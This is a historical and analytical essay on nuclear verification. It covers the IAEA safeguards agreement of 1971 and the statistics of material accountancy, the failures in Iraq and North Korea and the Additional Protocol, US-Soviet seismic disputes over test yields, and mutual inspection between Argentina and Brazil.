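In April 1970 the IAEA's board set up a Safeguards Committee to write a model agreement for all NPT members without nuclear weapons. Nearly 50 states sent delegates, who held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. The most influential were Werner Ungerer, a West German diplomat; Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company; and Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

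Kratzer came to Vienna hoping to keep the agency's existing rules, but had no clear instructions from Washington. He and Ungerer worked out the main compromises in restaurants, corridors and a swimming pool. The Soviet Union at first strongly opposed the strategic points, then accepted them, partly because it feared that West Germany would not ratify the treaty otherwise. Küntzel concludes that Ungerer achieved everything his government had asked for.

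The result, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, contains four main compromises:

- Each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them with independent measurements. Japan had demanded the same treatment as Euratom, so every state has to set up a national accounting system.
- On routine visits, inspectors normally go only to strategic points chosen in advance.
- The agreement caps the time inspectors can spend at each type of plant.
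- The IAEA must protect commercial secrets, and a state may refuse individual inspectors.

The cap on inspections is high for the most sensitive plants. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is 30 times the square root of its annual throughput or stock in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg could receive about 2,700 inspector-days, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. A small research reactor might receive one visit a year.

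The delegates left the meaning of "strategic point" partly open. One clause confines routine inspections to these points, while another defines them as the places where inspectors can obtain the information they need. The IAEA and each state therefore had to settle the matter plant by plant. Imai admitted in *Safeguards* (Imai and Ungerer, 1971) that delegates had not always shared an understanding of what they were agreeing to.

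Küntzel treats the agreement as a serious weakening of inspections, and it did end inspectors' routine right to go anywhere in a plant. But it also extended inspections to all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whereas the older rules had applied only to particular plants or shipments, usually because a supplier insisted. Ungerer argued that several industrial countries might never have ratified the NPT without the compromise. This is plausible, since West Germany and Japan made their membership depend on the inspection rules for years before ratifying the treaty in 1975 and 1976 respectively. Stricter rules would have been worse overall if they had kept both countries out.

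Euratom negotiated its own version of the agreement, and IAEA inspectors did not reach West Germany until March 1977. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, governments had become more worried about plants that enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The Soviet Union and the United States pressed for stronger inspections of these plants in Western Europe, and joint teams from Euratom and the IAEA began to carry them out.

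### How material accountancy works

Material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium and plutonium. At the end of each period, the operator compares what should be in the plant with what is there:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 560 kg, the material unaccounted for is 40 kg. The cause might be theft, measurement error or plutonium stuck in the pipes.

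The problem arises at "bulk-handling" plants, which process nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas. These include enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants. Inspectors can avoid it at most reactors, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that they can count.

INFCIRC/153 defines the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. It does not specify how much is significant, how soon is timely or how certain the detection must be. In the 1970s an expert group that advises the IAEA recommended numbers. The agency adopted the following goals, although it has since relaxed the time limits for some countries that accept wider inspections.

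| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which inspectors should detect its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

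The IAEA's detection times are meant to reflect how quickly a state could turn each nuclear material into a bomb, but they also reflect what plant operators would tolerate. In 1970 the agency estimated that a bomb could be made from separated plutonium in ten days. To be sure of giving a warning, inspectors would have had to take stock of a reprocessing plant every ten days, leaving the plant little time to operate. Küntzel reports that the agency's staff suggested quarterly stocktaking instead.

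The experts also recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These goals conflict because inspectors who investigate every small discrepancy will detect more thefts but also accuse more innocent operators. At this rate, an agency that checked 100 honest accounts a year would expect to raise five false alarms, each an implied accusation against a government.

If the measurements at the plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year share a 1% error, for example because someone calibrated an instrument badly, repeating them would not average the error out. The material unaccounted for would then have a standard deviation of 80 kg, even if nobody took anything.

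To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But they would miss a theft of exactly 132 kg half the time, because errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be larger by another 1.645 standard deviations:

Detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

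This is almost 33 significant quantities. If the operator took only one, 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so annual accounting would be almost useless against such a theft.

The IAEA once used the same formula to set realistic targets, as Lyman explains in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller applied it to the large reprocessing plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho and obtained 246 kg. The governments that had negotiated the rules already knew about the problem. Ramisch had told the Australians in 1968 that an uncertainty of 1 to 2% in the world's plutonium production could conceal enough for several hundred weapons by 1980.

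Lyman suggests tolerating more false alarms, as people do at airports. In this example, that would help only a little. If inspectors investigated every shortfall above 80 kg, they would raise false alarms 16% of the time, and the detectable loss would still be about 212 kg.

More frequent accounts help more against a sudden theft than a gradual one. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so the detectable loss in a monthly account would be about 22 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment. But twelve independent tests a year would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator could also take 8 kg in twelve monthly portions of about 0.7 kg, each far too small to notice. To detect a loss of 8 kg in the annual account, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error from 1% to 0.03%.

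Real plants have had discrepancies on this scale. At a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed that plutonium powder had stuck to the equipment, but the instruments measuring it had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted to cut the equipment open, and the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment and reduced the unaccounted-for material to less than 10 kg by late 1996. In 2003, Japan acknowledged that a nearby reprocessing plant had received 206 kg less plutonium than estimated. It later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay.

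These cases show that an honest operator may need years to clear itself of suspicion, and that a dishonest one could use the same explanations to gain time, though none of the cases is evidence of theft.

### Is a significant quantity too large?

Critics also argue that the IAEA's quantities are too large. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a more advanced design needs less. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg in its own rules. If a state can make a bomb from 4 kg, the IAEA could meet its goals and still miss the diversion of enough plutonium to make one.

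The usual defence of the 8 kg figure is that it includes the plutonium a state would lose in converting the material and shaping it into a weapon. This assumption is reasonable for a state building its first bomb, but less so for one with experienced designers. The stronger objection to a lower figure is cost. Moore estimates that halving the figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money. Member governments both pay for and undergo the inspections, so they have little reason to ask for more.

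The dispute matters most for stores, research centres and small plants, where inspectors can detect the loss of a few kilograms. At a plant where annual accounting can reliably detect only a loss of 263 kg, lowering the detection goal from 8 kg to 4 kg would achieve nothing without better measurements.

Defenders of the system reply that inspectors supplement accounting with other measures. They seal containers after measuring the contents, so that on later visits they need to check only the seal. Cameras record whether anyone has moved material between visits. At large plants, inspectors can be present continuously and use "near-real-time accountancy", which estimates the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant is running. An operator would have to defeat several of these measures at once. Imai argued that safeguards only had to make the risk of discovery high enough to deter a state,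 not catch it in the act.

This is a good answer for sealed stores, where nothing should move, but it is less convincing for a plant with kilometres of pipes, because a camera cannot show how much plutonium a liquid contains. Lyman points to the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, where a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium in 2004 and 2005. The operator had described its near-real-time accounting system as fully operational, yet eight months passed before anyone noticed a loss. The plant's accounting staff found the discrepancy before its safety staff did, which is some evidence that bookkeeping is useful, even though it was slow in this case. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* quotes the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded that the IAEA had not "been able to demonstrate that it can" safeguard large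 plants.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

The system's most serious failure occurred in Iraq, a party to the NPT, and did not involve measurement errors. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the reactor fuel. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they confirmed that all the declared material was still there.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges and by electromagnetic separation, a Manhattan Project method that other countries had abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also planned to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel between inspections.

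The designers of INFCIRC/153 concentrated on declared material because governments had asked them to protect it without disturbing industry. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this focus led the IAEA to repeatedly miss undeclared plants. Better accounting would not have helped, because the accounts covered only declared material.

The agreement did let the IAEA request a "special inspection" at other places if routine inspections did not provide enough information. The IAEA had never used this power to look for a secret plant, partly because it had no intelligence service to tell it where to look and partly because such a request would amount to an accusation.

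North Korea soon tested the IAEA's power to conduct special inspections. In 1992 inspectors took samples there, and laboratory analysis indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. Chemists had found the discrepancy with existing methods, but access to the sites depended on what other governments were prepared to do, and they did not force North Korea to comply.

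### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA began a review of its methods in 1993 and called it Programme 93+2 because it hoped to finish within two years, before the NPT's members met to decide on the treaty's future. Agency staff and outside specialists studied what traces a secret nuclear programme would leave and tested ways of finding them in countries that volunteered. They divided the proposed measures into those that existing agreements already allowed and those that needed new legal authority.

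Environmental sampling was the most important new technique. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the dust for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The proportions of isotopes in a single particle can show that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even if all the declared material is in place. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult.

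| Reform | What experts had to provide | What governments had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier notice of new plants, from 1992 | A list of the design details that inspectors need before construction | Change their reporting arrangements with the IAEA |
| Special inspections, which the board reaffirmed in 1992 | Evidence strong enough to justify a demand | Share intelligence, admit inspectors and put pressure on a state that refuses |
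| Environmental sampling, from the mid-1990s | Laboratories that can analyse single particles, and trials to show that the method works | Accept that existing agreements allowed it, and pay for the laboratories |
| The Additional Protocol, 1997 | A list of the research, equipment and buildings that a secret programme would need | Negotiate new rights of access, then sign and ratify them country by country |

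The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the protocol's principal author was Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer. A state that accepts the protocol must report on its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere in the country.

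Concern about industrial secrets arose again in the negotiations, so the protocol permits "managed access", under which an operator may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes as long as the inspectors can still resolve their questions. Germany, which had shaped the model agreement of 1971, was largely isolated this time. The discovery in Iraq had persuaded most governments to accept inspections that they had rejected when the danger was hypothetical. The experts could have described the gap in 1971, but they would probably not have won agreement to close it.

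The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risks, wrote in Asterisk in 2023 that it was in force in 140 states. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded in the early 2020s that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating 60 others that had accepted the protocol. For 45 countries that had not accepted it, the IAEA could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use, as with Iraq in 1990.

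Baker finds no known major failure of inspections in countries where the protocol is in force. This is encouraging but inconclusive, since a successful secret programme would not appear in the record and the states most likely to cheat can decline to join. Lyman notes that the IAEA's own head of safeguards has conceded that even the wider powers cannot guarantee that inspectors will discover every undeclared activity.

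## American and Soviet scientists measure tests together, 1986 to 1990

While other countries were admitting IAEA inspectors to their reactors, the United States and the Soviet Union kept each other's experts away from their nuclear test sites. Each side estimated the size of the other's underground tests from seismic waves recorded outside the other's territory. In the 1980s the American government used such estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty, and many seismologists thought the estimates were wrong. Scientists from the two countries then began measuring explosions together, first under a private agreement and later for their governments.

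### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismology had little influence on the figure. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

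The limit took effect in 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger warheads first. A companion treaty applied the same limit to single explosions for civil purposes, such as digging canals. The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were complying in the meantime.

The 1974 treaty required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct testing area, so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas and estimate yields more accurately. But President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate to pursue a complete ban, and senators later objected that the United States could not measure Soviet tests well enough. The United States was thus refusing to ratify partly because it lacked data that ratification would have supplied. However, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing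 Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that many experts doubted the value of the exchange because neither side could check the yields the other declared.

### Why lawful tests looked too large

The Nevada test site lies in a geologically young region, where hot and perhaps partly molten rock deep underground absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the energy well. An explosion of the same size therefore produces a larger seismic signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

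Seismologists later worked out a separate formula for each site, which Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) cite in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*. Here m is the magnitude calculated from body waves and Y is the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would calculate log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67, or a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a lawful test would seem to be about three times the limit.

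Analysts can avoid this error by subtracting a correction for "bias" from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The result is very sensitive to the size of the correction, as the same example shows.

| Correction to the magnitude | Calculated yield of a 150 kt Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | About 470 kt |
| 0.2 | About 265 kt |
| 0.4 | About 150 kt |

American scientists had evidence of the problem before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kilotons.

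### The argument over the correction

Soon after the limit took effect, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel chose the smaller correction because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. That caution is sensible when judging a rival's weapons but not when accusing it of cheating, because it makes lawful tests near the limit look like violations.

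In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) gave the official correction as 0.2 and argued that it should be 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Their best evidence came from surface waves, which lose little energy in the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, they compared yields estimated from surface waves with yields estimated from body waves using the Nevada formula. The body-wave estimates were three to four times as large, and a correction of 0.45 made the two agree at Semipalatinsk. A separate calculation from the travel times of body waves, which hot rock slows, also gave 0.45.

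Evernden and Marsh also pointed out that their correction made the pattern of Soviet test yields look like the American one. This argument is weaker because it assumes that both countries designed and tested weapons in much the same way.

Even with the larger correction, the estimated yields of the five largest recent Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh expected seismological details to explain the excess over the 150-kiloton limit, since an error of about 0.05 in the magnitude would account for it under their formula. They also argued that Soviet designers would gain nothing by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Their analysis is good evidence that the Soviets had not tested at 300 kilotons, but it could not rule out small violations.

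Some critics thought the correction was political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of introducing it to avoid confronting the Soviet Union over tests of about 300 kilotons. A political motive does not explain the Alaskan result or the surface waves. Seismologists also disagreed with one another. Bache, Romney and colleagues (1988) publicly challenged Evernden and Marsh in *Nuclear Test Estimates Yield Criticism*. Carl Romney's own estimates in 1959 had made monitoring look much harder than it was.

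The Livermore weapons laboratory had an interest in continued testing, but it found no evidence of Soviet cheating. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion. The best estimates for about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests were above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests above it. If a country tests exactly at the limit, about half of the estimates will be above it.

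Reagan administration officials also cited the uncertainty of seismic estimates, which they put at a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300, though a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below.

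A country that cheated repeatedly would have to be lucky each time. If the errors were purely random, a 200-kiloton test would have about a one-in-five chance of measuring below 150 kilotons, and five such tests would have about a one-in-2,500 chance of all measuring below it. This does not hold for an error in the bias correction, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore considered calibrating the Soviet site the most important improvement available.

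In June 1988 the director of the American arms control agency still told Congress that Soviet violations were "likely". Asked why, he said the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, treating uncertainty as evidence of a violation. The Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its report in February 1990.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed the agreement in Moscow with Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy. The NRDC did no seismological research of its own, so it hired university seismologists. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the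 first year's cost at $2.4 million. The report gives the purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, so the project was political advocacy as well as research.

The American government was not a party to the agreement, although the NRDC consulted the State Department and received quiet help from some officials. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests, according to *Sovetsko-amerikanskiy proyekt po monitoringu podzemnykh yadernykh ispytaniy* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history based partly on interviews with participants. The history also says that the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, saw the project as a way to show he was serious about arms control. The Academy could hardly have brought foreigners so close to a secret military site, against the wishes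 of two powerful ministries, without his approval.

The Americans installed portable seismometers in Kazakhstan in July 1986, at three places 200 to 300 km from the test site. They were not free to enter the test site, and for the first seven months they had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Gorbachev had suspended testing in August 1985. In 1987 they put more sensitive instruments in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there is less background vibration.

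In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions to calibrate the stations. Two explosions of nine tons had magnitudes of about 3.1. Khalturin and colleagues record that the third, of 20 tons on the test site itself, blew out of the ground and reached only 2.7. To estimate an explosion's yield, seismologists therefore need to know how well the ground contained it and what kind of rock surrounded it. One station 255 km away clearly recorded an explosion of about ten tons, although waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

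The experiments confirmed that rock in Kazakhstan absorbs less seismic energy than rock in Nevada. They also showed that three nearby stations could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons at a known test site, but they could not show how well a network would find a secret test elsewhere in a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even many stations inside the country might not identify an explosion below one or two kilotons if it was muffled in a cavity.

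Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists had already known most of the results. The project's main value was in showing politicians and the public what seismology could do. Before it began, Soviet censors had been cutting articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, including those that defended the Soviet Union.

The American government was less welcoming to the Soviet team. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of President Reagan's preferred measuring method. They declined and chose the sites from documents. The stations, two in Nevada and one in California, began operating in early 1988.

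The project also attracted attention in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, but Congress dropped the measure that autumn. The Natural Resources Defense Council gave its project some of the credit for the vote, though it had an interest in doing so. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that a government agency install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan, even as officials complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

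### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan preferred CORRTEX, a method that requires access to the test site. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments record how quickly this happens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable can change the calculated yield by about 50 kilotons.

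The Office of Technology Assessment compared the accuracy of CORRTEX with that of seismology:

| Method | Uncertainty near 150 kt |
|---|---|
| Seismology as the government then used it | Factor of 2 |
| Seismology combining several types of wave | Factor of about 1.5 |
| Seismology at a calibrated test site | Factor of about 1.3 |
| CORRTEX | Factor of about 1.3 |

Combining types of wave helps because their random errors are independent and partly cancel out. The figure for CORRTEX also has some support from *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim* (Pound and Kent, 1990), which analysed forty explosions and found an uncertainty of about 26% for yields above 40 kilotons. Administration witnesses called the Office's study "flawed" but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

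CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, because technicians must install the cable beforehand. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. Neither was neutral, as van der Vink had directed the Office's study and Paine worked for the NRDC. But they quote a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that opponents of further limits on testing regarded the method's shortcomings "as virtues".

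In 1987 the two governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help diplomats settle how to verify the 1974 treaty. The specialists proposed trying the competing methods on real nuclear tests, and the foreign ministers signed an agreement to do so in May 1988. The United States exploded the first device in Nevada on 17 August, with Soviet scientists present. The Soviet Union exploded the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with Americans present.

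The Nevada results embarrassed the American government. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The CORRTEX readings were well within the method's normal error for a 140-kiloton test, so they were not evidence of a violation. But the administration had accused the Soviet Union on the basis of readings that also had an innocent explanation.

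*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives the Soviet explosion a yield of 113 kilotons, calculated from seismic waves. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) presented the experiments as proof that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on the host country. Two explosions were too few to show which method was more accurate, but they gave seismologists an independent check on the bias. Amramina and Pilipenko report that Soviet and American specialists who used the results concluded that no test at Semipalatinsk had broken the limit. The measurements do not support so firm a conclusion, because they could not rule out that a test had slightly exceeded the limit.

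Outsiders could not fully check the results because the United States refused to publish the yields that the Soviet Union had given it for the joint test and five earlier ones. An NRDC scientist testified that Soviet officials had agreed to publication, but the American ambassador to the talks said the two sides had reached no such agreement.

In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification protocols. For tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, the protocols allow both seismic and on-site measurement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Senate approved the treaties unanimously in September, and they took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so American scientists never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion.

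Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces later cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories to these meetings.

### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists helped change Soviet policy, including on nuclear testing. Western scientists supplied ideas and evidence, which their Soviet colleagues took to the leadership. Because power in the Soviet Union was so centralised, an adviser with access to Gorbachev, such as Velikhov, could have great influence.

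The main objection to crediting the scientists is that Gorbachev had already chosen restraint and used them to make his policy more convincing. He suspended testing in August 1985, nine months before the NRDC agreement, and repeatedly urged Reagan to join him. The idea of foreign monitoring stations was not new either. The Soviet Union had accepted control posts in principle in 1958. In 1979 it accepted an American proposal for a station at Obninsk, but the United States abandoned the plan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

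The suspension began before the NRDC project, so the project did not cause it, but earlier contacts may have influenced it. The evidence for Evangelista's argument is stronger on how Gorbachev carried out his policy. Two ministries opposed monitoring agreements with the United States, and the American government would not join the suspension. Velikhov and the NRDC gave Gorbachev a way to admit foreign instruments without a treaty. He may have been using the scientists, but he also depended on them for an option that neither government had offered.

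The scientists' influence had limits. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, even though the American stations were already in Kazakhstan. It then accepted CORRTEX, although the seismologists preferred seismic methods. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that the government had wanted "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations while it sought agreements on other weapons.

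Public protest had a clearer effect on the Semipalatinsk test site. In February 1989 two underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air, and a mass movement in Kazakhstan demanded an end to testing there. The site's last explosion took place that October, and Kazakhstan closed it in August 1991.

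## Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a uranium enrichment programme that no foreign inspector could visit. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC, which remains the only two-country body of its kind. The physics societies of both countries had been asking for mutual inspection since 1983, though others had suggested it earlier and nuclear officials designed the system.

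### Two enrichment programmes

Both programmes began under military rule. At Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, a company spun off from Argentina's atomic energy commission built a plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pushing uranium gas through porous barriers. The military government announced the plant in November 1983, three weeks before handing power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges at Aramar, near Iperó in the state of São Paulo. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) dates the start of operations there to 1982. Brazil did not announce that it could enrich uranium until 1987.

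Brazil's navy wanted fuel for submarines and argued against building weapons. According to the political scientist Matias Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, some Brazilian officers did want a weapons programme one day, but they never prevailed. The armed forces had nevertheless dug deep shafts at Cachimbo in the Amazon, apparently for nuclear tests. The press revealed the shafts in 1986, and the government denied their purpose until 1990.

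Neither country would join the NPT, because they considered its two classes of member discriminatory. Argentina signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, but did not ratify it, while Brazil ratified it but refused to be bound until every country in the region had joined. The IAEA therefore inspected only particular plants, mostly those built with foreign help.

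The two governments came together because both resented outside pressure. In 1977 President Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold sensitive technology that Brazil had expected to buy, while Argentina was quarrelling with the United States over inspections of a planned reactor. The two neighbours settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, and in May 1980 their military presidents signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.

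### What the physics societies asked for

In December 1983 the presidents of the Brazilian Physics Society and the Argentine Physics Association, Fernando de Souza Barros and Luis Másperi, signed a declaration asking their governments to cooperate on nuclear matters and agree on mutual control. In January 1984 the Argentine association urged Alfonsín to end military interference in the nuclear programme. That July both societies joined their Mexican counterpart in calling for mutual inspection throughout Latin America and the Caribbean. From then on the Argentine and Brazilian societies issued a joint statement every year.

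The societies made their most detailed proposal in April 1988, at a symposium in Buenos Aires that physics students helped organise. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, recalls that the societies condemned any work on nuclear weapons and called for strict civilian control. They also proposed inspections and parliamentary oversight of nuclear plants in both countries, including Pilcaniyeu and Iperó, and offered to supply the technical help.

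| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Paul Findley, an American congressman | Proposes mutual inspection to both governments |
| 3 December 1983 | Brazil's foreign minister and Argentina's incoming one | Discuss a joint promise not to make nuclear explosives |
| December 1983 | Physics societies | Ask for mutual control |
| July 1984 | Physics societies | Call for mutual inspection across the region |
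| March to May 1985 | Alfonsín's government | Proposes mutual inspection to Brazil's new civilian government |
| November 1985 | Alfonsín and President José Sarney of Brazil | Set up a joint working group on nuclear policy |
| July 1987 | Sarney | Visits Pilcaniyeu |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín | Visits Iperó |
| April 1988 | Physics societies | Propose inspections with parliamentary oversight |
| November 1990 | Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor | Adopt a common accounting system with mutual inspections |
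| July 1991 | Both governments | Sign the agreement that creates ABACC |

The physicists were about 15 months ahead of Alfonsín's first known proposal for inspections, but they did not originate the idea. Americas Quarterly (2015) credits Findley with the first such proposal, which Argentina's military government liked but Brazil dismissed as one man's initiative. In 1974 Werner Ungerer, the West German diplomat who helped shape the NPT's inspection rules, had suggested a South American version of Euratom.

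Officials were also talking in private. The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* uses Brazilian documents to show that the foreign ministers' conversation of December 1983 continued consultations that had begun in 1980. The ministers discussed a promise not to build nuclear explosives. The physicists were asking for more, because it is harder for a government to offer to admit inspectors than to make that promise.

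It is unclear whether the physicists influenced Alfonsín. The account of the 1983 declaration comes from its two signatories. Másperi described it in a 1999 article, and Souza Barros co-wrote *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts*. Their accounts are good evidence that they signed the declaration but weaker evidence that it mattered. Freire Junior and colleagues themselves say mainly that the societies' statements influenced the public and reinforced a course the governments were already taking. By the 1988 symposium, the presidents were opening the plants themselves.

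### From visits to inspections

Presidential visits build confidence but do not verify nuclear activities. Alfonsín wanted more than visits, and a draft statement of October 1985 in the Wilson Center's digital archive would have committed both countries to "a system of mutual guarantees". The declaration he and Sarney signed in November created a working group instead.

Brazil's reluctance has two explanations. The historical study *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025) points to military pressure on Sarney. In an interview republished by Defesa Aérea & Naval as *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*, Sarney denies this and says that Brazil was hiding how far behind Argentina it was. The dates partly support Sarney, since Alfonsín saw Iperó only after Brazil had announced that it could enrich uranium. But regular inspections took another three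 years to agree on, and by then Brazil had little of that gap left to hide.

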